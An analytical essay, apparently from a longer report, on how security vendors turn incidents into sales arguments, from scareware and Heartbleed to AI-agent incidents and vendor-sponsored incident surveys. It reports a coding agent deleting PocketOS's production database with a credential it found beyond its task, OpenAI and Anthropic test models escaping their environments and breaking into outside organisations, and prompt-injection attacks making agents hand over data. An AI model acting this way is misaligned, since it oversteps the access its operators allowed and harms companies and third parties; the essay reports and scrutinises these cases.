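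Commercial research helped to expose scareware too. A researcher at McAfee, which sold genuine antivirus software, found that Innovative Marketing had about 600 employees, many of them in an office complex in Kyiv. MIT Technology Review reported that the company had logged 4.5 million orders in 11 months of 2008, which suggested that the fraud might be even bigger than the FTC had alleged. McAfee's commercial interest in exposing fake antivirus software doesn't make the findings less useful.

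Software flaws are a better test of whether publicity leads to repairs, because outsiders can often count who has installed the fix. In April 2014 the security company Codenomicon announced a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let attackers read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Codenomicon called it Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website. Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) describes how other researchers then gave flaws names such as Stagefright, Meltdown and Spectre.

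According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, a Google employee found the flaw on March 21, and Codenomicon found it independently on April 2. Three days later, Codenomicon bought a web domain for the name Heartbleed, two days before the public learned of the flaw. Codenomicon suggested that 66% of encrypted websites were vulnerable, a figure that reflected the market share of two popular server programs. Durumeric and colleagues estimated the true share at 24–55% of encrypted sites among the million most popular websites, so the marketing overstated how common the flaw was, though not how serious it was.

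Website operators responded quickly to Heartbleed. All but five of the hundred most popular sites were safe within a day of the announcement. Among encrypted sites in the top million, the vulnerable share fell from 11.5% two days after the announcement to 3.1% in early June, mostly in the first two weeks. Durumeric and colleagues found that operators fixed Heartbleed somewhat faster than a similarly serious 2008 flaw in the OpenSSL package of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The researchers thought publicity had probably helped but could not isolate its effect, and much else about the web had changed in the six years between the two flaws.

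The publicity about Heartbleed also alerted attackers. Researchers found no attempts to exploit the flaw in the network records they had from before the announcement, but the first attempt came within 22 hours afterward. Several operating system makers had received no advance warning, which delayed the fix for their users.

Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues randomly divided the contacts for the servers that were still vulnerable into two groups, and emailed each contact in one group a list of their vulnerable machines. Eight days later, 39.5% of the contacts in that group had begun installing the fix, compared with 26.8% of those who had not yet been emailed. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed, but many had missed some of their machines or did not control them directly. At that stage, a list of affected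 machines helped more than another general warning would have.

It is less clear whether a catchy name helps. CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* reported figures from Secunia, a Danish security company. Within 40 days of the Heartbleed news, more than 100 software makers had fixed 600 products. A later set of OpenSSL flaws, which had no nickname, led 20 makers to fix 50 products. After 100 days, only 75 of the roughly 200 products that Secunia thought needed fixing had been fixed, but the later flaws may also have been less urgent.

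IBM came to the opposite conclusion in 2015. It found that after two months, operators had fixed just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed, close to the rate for a flaw in Cordova, a toolkit for building mobile apps. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, also doubts that names speed up repairs, noting that a 2017 search still found more than 200,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed. But that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices would have remained vulnerable if the flaw had been known only by a number.

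Cris Thomas, who worked on IBM's security testing team, told Axios in 2019 that the team rarely came across Heartbleed any more but still found two Windows flaws known by their numbers, MS08-067 and MS17-010, "all the time". This is only weak evidence that memorable names help get flaws fixed, because MS17-010 was also well known. The WannaCry ransomware had spread through it in 2017, using attack code with the memorable name EternalBlue.

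The evidence for disclosing vulnerabilities is stronger than the evidence for giving them names and logos. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to issue a fix, and that immediate disclosure brought the fix forward by almost 29 days. A plain technical notice can count as disclosure, so this benefit does not require a marketing campaign.

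Marketing can also make people fix the wrong flaws first. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Axios that companies without a mature process prioritise flaws with names because customers ask about them. In 2016 researchers promoted a flaw called Badlock before releasing the details, and many in the industry were annoyed when it proved much less severe than the publicity suggested. Red Hat judged that only two of the many named flaws of 2020 deserved extra explanation for its customers. That year the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, began generating neutral names automatically. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* quotes Leigh Metcalf, a researcher at the center, as arguing that people who find flaws often give them sensational names to attract attention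 to their work.

### What carries over to AI agents

Office Depot both checked customers' computers for problems and sold the repairs, and a company that accepts a vendor's free assessment of its agents is in a similar position to those customers. The company can test the assessment as the Seattle television station did, by including something that should pass, such as an agent that can only look up the weather. If the assessment rates that agent as dangerous too, its warnings about the others are weak evidence of danger.

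Vendors probably also choose which agent incidents to cover in the way they chose hacking campaigns. If so, a clever new attack on a famous company will get plenty of coverage, while a charity whose badly configured agent deletes its records will get little. This is a prediction, since the reports Maschmeyer and colleagues studied end in 2018. Vendors might now have more reason to cover ordinary mistakes with agents, because they sell products meant to prevent them.

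IBM's original method suits large agent developers and large security vendors. Either can hint that a younger competitor will not be around to support its product, and the hint may be fair because so many startups are being bought. The method works best on customers who would find it hard to switch later. Common standards for connecting agents to other software would weaken it, as earlier standards did for IBM.

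Scareware sellers could report viruses on clean computers. The weaknesses of AI agents are real, and developers themselves demonstrate them, so sellers of agent security products are more likely to exaggerate how often attacks succeed in practice or how many their products stop. Their buyers are also more likely to have security staff to consult than the people who saw fake virus alerts were.

Heartbleed had a complete fix that anyone could install without buying a security product, so people could act on a warning even if its publisher had something to sell. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so readers of a warning can either remove an agent's unnecessary permissions at little cost or buy a product that blocks some attacks. A vendor that publishes the warning has a reason to emphasize the product. Progress is also harder for outsiders to measure, because researchers can count the copies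 of an agent exposed to the internet but usually cannot see what a company allows its internal agents to do.

Flaws in AI agents may be easier to repair in one respect than flaws in earlier software. Two days after the Heartbleed announcement, operators still had about two million servers to fix. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers can often correct a flaw for all its customers at once. Publicity that embarrasses that developer into fixing a flaw could therefore protect people who never read about it.

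## How an agent incident becomes a sales argument

Vendors often turn an agent incident into a sales argument by picking an event, naming its cause, arguing that every buyer faces the same danger, and presenting a product as the missing control. Each step can be honest, but the vendor chooses the event, the cause and the control. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of a small software company called PocketOS, and within a week at least seven vendors had commented on it. Their accounts are easy to compare because the facts of the incident are unusually well documented.

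### What happened at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday, April 24, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

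To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

Crane published this account about 30 hours later, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday, April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" off site. Abdelwahab's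 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, says the customer got everything back. So PocketOS and its customers had about three days of serious disruption but apparently lost no data permanently.

Both main accounts come from interested parties. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted a lawyer, while Railway had customers to reassure. The two sides agree on the sequence of events but not on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, but admitted that the choice was not obvious during set-up.

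### Why vendors chose this incident

Vendors had plenty of other incidents to write about. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199, of which 67 involved coding agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), whose project page is on the website of the vendor Enkrypt AI, has 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. The registry separates events that caused harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It counts a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

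The PocketOS incident made a good story. It involved a real company with customers, the founder had named the products involved, and the deletion was memorably quick. Two vendors put "nine seconds" in their headlines. The agent also gave a "confession" when Crane asked it to explain itself: "I violated every principle I was given".

Vendors treated this reply as a reliable account of what happened. Zenity wrote that the agent "knew the rules", and Darren Guccione, head of the password-management company Keeper Security, stressed that the agent had "decided" to delete the data. But Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The reply is not a log of what led to the deletion. Moreover, the one rule the agent quoted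 at length banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command. The agent plainly broke the spirit of that rule, but a reader of the vendors' summaries would assume that it had ignored an explicit ban.

### The cause each vendor named

The incident had several causes. The agent went beyond its task, a powerful token was in a file it could read, Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. A vendor could therefore name a true cause that its product addresses.

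P0 Security sells access controls. In its article *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did*, Duggal calls the model "incidental" and blames the token, which had broad powers and no expiry tied to its use. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, also published the article. Duggal recommends giving agents permissions on request, for one task and for a limited time. Duggal also says that Railway did not let customers limit their tokens, which Abdelwahab contradicts. The disagreement matters commercially because, if narrower tokens were available, PocketOS could have used one without buying anything.

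Zenity, which sells software that evaluates what an agent is trying to do, concluded nearly the opposite. It wrote that "the problem wasn't the credential" but what the agent decided to do with it. It argued that tools that manage credentials could not have helped, because the token was valid and the agent's actions were all technically permitted. But if the token had not allowed deletion, Railway would have refused the request whatever the agent intended.

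The PocketOS agent did not need the token at all. Zenity's argument works better for an agent whose job includes deleting old volumes. That agent needs permission to delete, and narrower permissions may not stop it from deleting the wrong volume, so some check on what it is doing could help.

Apono sells temporary permissions that depend partly on an agent's stated purpose, so its product addresses both the token and the decision. *Nine Seconds to Delete a Database* (Avner, 2026) accordingly names both as necessary conditions: "Take away either condition and the incident doesn't happen." That is right, so a weaker token would have prevented the incident, but Avner warns readers against stopping at that fix. Avner's proposal that an engineer approve dangerous actions is sensible, and Crane had asked for something similar.

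Rubrik, a backup company that also sells controls for agents, gave a fuller account. *Nine Seconds* (2026) describes three failures: the exposed token, the unchecked deletion and the backups stored with the data. It then presents a product with a layer for each. Its advice is useful even to readers who don't buy the product. For instance, it suggests rating each credential by what it could destroy and checking that no single login can reach both the live data and the last clean copy. *How an AI Agent Deleted Production Data and Its Backups* (Cullen and Shai, 2026), from another backup vendor, Eon, emphasises the backups and argues that they must be somewhere an agent's credentials cannot reach.

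The companies directly involved gave their own accounts. Railway blamed an old route into its system that lacked the protections of its control panel, and recommended its newer tools for agents. Crane said little about PocketOS's own choices, such as keeping the token in a file and relying on backups in the same volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Crane quoted this warning but called it "buried".

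Crane also compared the incident with Cursor's safety claims, saying the company's documentation described guardrails that "can stop" actions that might destroy a live system. One failure does not refute a claim that guardrails *can* stop such actions, but a customer would reasonably have read it as a stronger promise. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

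### From one company to every company

To sell to companies other than PocketOS, a vendor has to present the incident as a risk they share. Rubrik called it a "preview of the operating environment every enterprise just inherited". In IT Security Guru's *Lessons from the PocketOS Incident* (2026), Aaron Rose of the vendor Check Point described it as a visible example of a much wider and largely unreported pattern. He may be right, but outsiders cannot measure how common such incidents are if companies do not report them.

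For more specific support, Avner cited Anthropic's own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for other credentials when it could not get the access it needed. Avner's article called this "Different model, different scenario, same overreach pattern." But the PocketOS agent also used Claude Opus 4.6, so the tests are better evidence about that model than about agents in general.

Other evidence suggests that this kind of failure recurs. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* puts 27 incidents in a category called "unchecked authority", where agents took serious actions for which a human process would have required confirmation, a limit or narrower access. But the catalogue does not show how many companies gave agents similar access without trouble. A company is much less exposed to the failure at PocketOS if its agents cannot reach a credential for its live data.

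Vendors and others also kept reporting the data as lost after Railway had recovered it. Three days after Crane announced the recovery, Rubrik wrote that recovery would "be measured in weeks". Zenity's undated account says that three months of reservations, payments and vehicle assignments were "all gone". In August, *AI Agents and Data Loss* (2026), from Storware, another backup vendor, still opened with the deletion of the database and every backup attached to it. The mistake also appears outside sales material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a technical guide, describes a nine-second deletion that matches this one and says the backups "could not be recovered".

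These writers may have relied on Crane's first post, which probably had far more readers than the correction. But leaving out the recovery makes an incident look more damaging, which benefits companies that sell protection. The recovery supports backup vendors' advice, since separate copies saved the data. It also weakens their case for buying a backup product, because the hosting company had made those copies without PocketOS buying one.

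### Whether ordinary measures would have been enough

PocketOS could probably have avoided most of the damage without a product designed for AI agents. The simplest measure was keeping the token out of files the agent could read. A less powerful token would also have helped, depending on how it was limited. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted the live database, but PocketOS may have needed the token to manage its live domains. In that case, it needed one that could change domains but not delete storage. In the post, Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that cover fewer projects or environments, but does not say that they allow fewer kinds of action. So Crane's request for tokens limited by type of action still made sense.

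Railway's control panel already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. If it had, Crane could have cancelled the deletion, and Crane's customers would not have spent Saturday reconstructing their bookings. Railway extended the 48-hour window to that route within a week, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

A separate backup would have limited the loss, though it would not have stopped the deletion. If PocketOS had exported its database every night and stored the copy elsewhere, it would have had to reconstruct at most a day's bookings, rather than three months' worth, while it waited for Railway. Railway's documentation now recommends such exports in case a customer deletes a whole volume.

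Customers cannot rely on their hosting company to recover deleted data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had accidentally deleted the contents of a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were "very different" because the PocketOS agent had deleted the storage volume itself, and Railway keeps safeguards for that kind of event.

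*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test for all these measures. It scores AI systems from 0 to 3 on whether their limits were technically enforceable, and a written instruction earns a low score if the agent can still do what the instruction forbids. A free token that lacks permission to delete can pass this test where an expensive security product that only warns may fail.

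None of this shows that ordinary measures generally work better than specialised products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which covers isolating agents, defending them against prompt injection and independently checking their work, says its evidence on containment includes no controlled comparison of these practices. Specialised products may also be more useful to companies unlike PocketOS. A small company can look through its files for tokens, but a company with thousands of tokens may need software to find the dangerous ones.

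### When developers' tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI had told its models to attempt difficult attacks in an isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). For the test, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

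Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had also removed safeguards on purpose, but it had not meant to give these models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the problem to a misconfigured test environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one per 47,000, and later found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. The rate is weak evidence about office agents because they are not usually told to hack.

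Each commentator found support in the incident for what they already offered. *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* (Laurie, 2026), written for the identity vendor Ping Identity, treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a lesson about credentials. This was partly justified, since OpenAI's models had used stolen credentials, but they had also exploited previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI invited defenders to apply for access to its most capable security models. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that AI safety would be solved "in the open", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

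By October, the trade press had turned the incidents into general advice. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, conceded that the incidents "may not be broadly applicable" to businesses that do not test advanced hacking models, but then offered those businesses lessons from executives at GuidePoint Security, Optiv, BDO and other firms that sell security services or advice. Kristin Lowery of Optiv called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern". Rocky Giglio said companies should know which agents they run and what those agents can access. Giglio's company sells a service that helps customers find this out.

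Alspach also suggested a more serious argument for generalising, which is that if AI developers with expert safety teams cannot keep agents within limits, companies without such teams may do worse. But the developers had asked their models to hack and had removed safeguards, so their failures are weak evidence about an agent that processes invoices. A more relevant similarity is that OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and the PocketOS agent also went well beyond its task to remove an obstacle. That is a good reason to limit what agents can access. The executives' advice to list agents, keep logs and restrict permissions is also sound, but companies already had good reason to follow it before July.

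### Incidents that vendors create

A vendor can also demonstrate an attack itself instead of waiting for an incident. At the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in 2025, Zenity Labs presented prompt injection attacks that made widely used agents hand over data. Zenity said that in one attack, an email led an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to send customer records to an outside address. Microsoft issued a fix, so the research had a practical benefit.

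Zenity later discussed these attacks and PocketOS in the same article, calling them "the two sides of the agentic security problem", and argued that older kinds of security product could stop neither. Microsoft's fix suggests the flaw was real. But Zenity's researchers chose which agents to attack and how, so their success does not show how often such attacks work against the agents companies use every day.

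### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

Developers also publish threat reports about attackers who misuse their models. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in for only a few important decisions. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

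The report acknowledged a serious misuse of Anthropic's product, but it also supported a sales argument. Anthropic said the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude important for defence, and it advised security teams to try AI for tasks such as detecting threats. OpenAI drew much the same lesson from the Hugging Face incident eight months later. A developer can thus argue that defenders should respond to powerful models by using such models more widely, which may be true but was not tested by either incident.

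The security blogger djnn and other critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Threat reports often include these traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can look for them in their own records. Without these indicators, readers could not check whether the same group had attacked them or compare Anthropic's account with independent evidence.

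There are reasonable replies to part of this objection. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so those who most urgently needed technical details may have received them privately. Attackers can also change internet addresses quickly, and this group mostly used widely available tools, which would have made many indicators less useful to defenders. These replies do not help outsiders verify the report, however. Even good indicators could not have confirmed the 80–90% estimate, because only Anthropic had the records of what Claude did. Anthropic did correct one figure soon after publication, changing its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

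MITRE, an American non-profit, later listed the campaign in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. The listing gives defenders a standard description of the campaign and shows that MITRE thought the report worth including. But MITRE compiles the catalogue largely from published reports, so the entry should not count as an independent source for Anthropic's claims.

### Calling an agent "rogue"

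In July 2026, the German broadcaster DW ran a story headlined "OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" (Fatimah, 2026). OpenAI's own statement did not use the word "rogue". The word suggests a disloyal employee who has escaped supervision, and it draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's task, tools and permissions, which can help a developer whose decisions contributed to an incident.

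*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultancy's essay, makes this criticism at length. It quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposing "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, records later showed that it had followed its instructions. His account only partly fits the 2026 incidents. OpenAI told its models to hack, but not to leave the test environment, and nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Brinsa notes that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had been given.

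A developer can get some of the same benefit without using the word. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which describes a containment failure in terms that also advertise the model. But in the same statement OpenAI said plainly that it had reduced the safeguards itself.

To vendors, a rogue agent resembles an insider threat, which companies already pay to control. Rik Ferguson of the vendor Forescout said after the PocketOS incident, "The insider threat is no longer only a person." The comparison is partly useful because an agent with valid credentials can do the same damage as an employee. But it can lead buyers to look for suspicious motives when they could start by removing an unnecessary permission.

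Rejecting the word "rogue" can also help a company sell its product. P0 Security blamed permissions, which its product manages. Writing for the database-tool company Prisma, Madden (2026) called such deletions "tool failures" in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Railway made the boldest claim. Abdelwahab wrote that its server for connecting agents offers only a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". A fixed set of tools does prevent an agent from using others through that server, but the agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project or find another token in a file.

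## How surveys produce high rates of agent incidents

A story about one company doesn't show buyers how often agents go wrong, so vendors also publish surveys. In February 2026, Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. In a new Gravitee survey nine months later, the figure was 52%, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

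Other surveys differ even more. The lowest rate, 19.5%, is in NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), which has the same title as Gravitee's report. The highest, 98%, is in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which announced a study supported by Rubrik. Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes a survey by Trellix, and Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* describes one by Salt Security. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) describes one that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) carried out for Cequence Security.

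In April the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, announced two surveys five days apart. Zenity paid for *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and Token Security paid for *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). VentureBeat, a news site, ran its own survey for *The agent security gap*. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites an Arkose Labs survey about what companies expect. Cisco's 2025 survey covered AI incidents of every kind.

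| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust, Aug–Sept 2025 | Agent security | 164 security and data leaders | "a security incident related to AI agents" | 19.5% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, Sept and Nov 2025 | Agent security | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Radar Digital on Salt Security, Oct 2026 | API security | More than 380 professionals | Confirmed or suspected unexpected or unauthorised action | 49.8% |
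| DIGIT on Gravitee, Nov 2026 | Agent management | 900 technology leaders | Security or privacy incident experienced | 52% |
| VentureBeat, June 2026 | News and research | 107 companies | Confirmed incident or near-miss | 54% |
| Mascellino on EMA for Cequence, Sept 2026 | API and agent security | 202 technology and security leaders | Agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, Jan 2026 | Identity controls for agents | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident | 65% |
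| Cisco, 2025 | Networking and security | 8,000 business and security leaders | Any AI-related security incident | 86% |
| Gravitee, Feb 2026 | Agent management | 750 technology executives | Incident experienced or suspected | 88% |
| Pogorelec on Trellix, Oct 2026 | Threat detection and response | 600 security chiefs | Agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident | 95% |
| Stojan on Arkose Labs, Feb 2026 | Fraud and bot prevention | 300 enterprise leaders | Expects a material incident within 12 months | 97% |
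| Economist Enterprise for Rubrik, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Backup and agent controls | 804 executives at firms running agents | "Disruptive" agent-related incident | 98% |

### What counts as an incident

NeuralTrust published the question it asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?", which respondents could answer yes or no. For most of the other surveys, the wording comes from press releases and news articles that paraphrase the question, but even the paraphrases show that the surveys measured different things.

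Gravitee's 88% includes firms that only suspected an incident. Some suspicions are right, and a firm with poor logs may be unable to confirm them. But a false alarm counts as much as a leak of customer data, and Gravitee's announcement gives no separate figure for confirmed incidents. Salt Security's 49.8% has the same problem, and Radar Digital warns that the figure is not a rate of proven violations.

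The word "suspected" may also explain part of the fall in Gravitee's figure from 88% to 52%, since DIGIT describes the later figure as the share of firms that had "experienced" an incident. In the November results, 58% of respondents had revoked an agent's access during a live security incident, but only 52% reported an agent incident. Either some of them cut off an agent as a precaution during an unrelated attack or did so more than a year before the survey, or some gave contradictory answers.

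VentureBeat separated confirmed incidents (18%) from near-misses that companies caught before any harm (36%). Near-misses matter because a company may not catch the next one, but they can also mean that a control worked. If an approval step stops an agent from deleting the wrong file, the company counts toward the combined 54%, while a company that never notices such mistakes does not.

An agent can exceed its scope without causing harm, for example by opening a folder it does not need. EMA found that 65% of companies had seen agents act out of scope, but only 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation. Another 35.6% caught a near-miss, so near-misses account for more than half of the 65%.

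Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, found that 53% of respondents said agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", while 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, concluded that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His claim goes further than the survey because it treats every answer except "never" as routine. The remaining 39% may include people who answered "rarely" or did not know.

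Surveys that ask whether something has happened at least once also produce high rates at large companies. Trellix surveyed companies with more than 1,000 employees and counted any insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system. If one insider incident in twenty involved an agent, a company with 60 insider incidents a year would have a 95% chance of at least one incident involving an agent (1 − 0.95^60, if the incidents are independent). Pogorelec points out that the 95% figure doesn't measure how many incidents were serious. Trellix's respondents attributed an average of 28% of insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to careless people and 29% to malicious people.

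Combining several kinds of event also raises the reported rate. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers in which three in four organisations had at least one AI-related security issue "or warning sign". Only about a quarter reported each specific problem, such as an agent accessing data it should not have seen.

Arkose Labs' 97% figure measures how many leaders expect a material incident, not how many have had one. The company defined a material incident broadly, to include financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure. Because the forecast has a deadline, Arkose could check it by asking the same 300 leaders in February 2027 what happened.

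A survey summary can also make expectations look like experience. NeuralTrust's summary reports that one in five organisations had a breach, then that "40% estimate financial losses of $1–10 million", but later pages explain that these respondents were guessing what a major incident would cost. The summary also states that 72% of organisations "have implemented or are scaling AI agents", but when asked about adoption, 46% said they had not started and another 40% said they were still running pilots or trials.

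### Why sampling error cannot explain the spread

Surveys of random samples vary by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number of respondents. For VentureBeat's 54% of 107 companies, that is 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46/107), or about 9 percentage points either way. The range is therefore roughly 45% to 63%. (The 54% itself seems to come from adding two rounded figures. Other percentages in the report imply that 57 companies had an incident or near-miss, which is 53%.)

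Trellix's 95%, from a sample of 600, has a margin of error of less than 2 points, so even the top of VentureBeat's range is 30 points below the bottom of Trellix's. NeuralTrust's 19.5% has a margin of 6 points and is even further below Trellix's range.

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys are easier to compare because the same organisation ran both online, with about the same number of IT and security professionals. One found an incident rate of 47% and the other 65%. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points between samples of this size. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably explain much of the 18-point gap. Companies may also have had more incidents by January 2026 than in autumn 2025, but two to four months is a short time for such a large rise.

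Gravitee's rate fell by 36 points between its two surveys, far more than their margins of error of 2 and 3 points. A change in the question or in who answered it seems a more likely cause than agents becoming safer in 2026, because the share of firms with more than 150 agents more than doubled between April and November, which gave firms more chances for incidents.

These margins also assume random samples, but VentureBeat acknowledges that its respondents selected themselves. A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in who is sampled, so a biased survey with 8,000 respondents can have a tiny margin and still be badly wrong.

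Sampling error matters more for comparisons within a small survey. VentureBeat found that 47 of 74 companies where agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of 22 (40.9%) where each agent had its own. It wrote that the 23-point difference "suggests significance". The margin of error on that difference is also about 23 points, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Giving agents separate credentials is still sensible, but there are better reasons for it than this comparison.

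### Who asks and who answers

Surveys that include companies without agents find lower rates of agent incidents. Nearly half of NeuralTrust's respondents worked at organisations that had not started using agents. If all the incidents happened at the other organisations, the rate among them was about 36%, almost double the published figure. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise sample worked at a company that was already running agents and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. That makes a higher rate plausible, but it does not account for the difference between 36% and 98%.

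Companies that have had an incident may also be more likely to answer a survey about them. Suppose 20% of companies have had one, and those companies are three times as likely to respond as the rest. The survey will report a rate of about 43% (0.6/1.4), even if everyone answers honestly. A larger sample would not reduce this bias unless the sponsor also persuaded less interested companies to respond.

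Security chiefs who answer these surveys also have a reason to report incidents if they want a bigger budget, or to keep quiet if they fear blame. In the Trellix survey, 69% of security chiefs worried about their own liability. NeuralTrust collected answers anonymously, which should have reduced the fear of blame but also made the answers impossible to check.

Most of the sponsors influenced the questions. Zenity and Token Security each paid for their surveys and helped write the questionnaires, although the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the results. Zenity sells software that monitors what agents do, and its survey emphasized agents exceeding their permissions. Token sells tools for finding agents and managing their identities, and its survey's headline finding was that 82% of enterprises had discovered agents they did not know about. The Rubrik study concluded that companies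 should assume disruption will happen and spend more on recovery, which Rubrik sells. The opening keynote at a Rubrik conference was about the results.

Vendors also have a reason to want buyers to think they have already had an incident. VentureBeat found that 52.6% of companies with a confirmed incident planned to buy or replace agent security tools within 90 days, against 14% of companies with neither an incident nor a near-miss. The first group had only 19 companies, but the difference is large.

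Sponsorship alone doesn't determine the result. NeuralTrust sells agent security and would benefit from a high figure, but it asked a plain question and published the lowest rate.

### How a few wrong answers can add up

In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft explained how a single false answer can ruin an estimate of losses. Suppose one person in a survey of 1,000 wrongly claims to have lost $50,000. If the results are scaled up to a population of 200 million, that answer represents 200,000 people and adds $10 billion to the estimated total. Opposite errors cannot cancel it, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

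An exaggerated answer distorts the results of a yes-or-no question less, since it counts as only one "yes". But when incidents are rare, mistaken answers still raise the measured rate. If 5% of companies have had an incident and a tenth of the others wrongly say they have, the measured rate will be 14.5%. If a tenth of the companies with an incident fail to mention it, the rate falls by only half a point. When most companies have had incidents, the same error rates lower the result.

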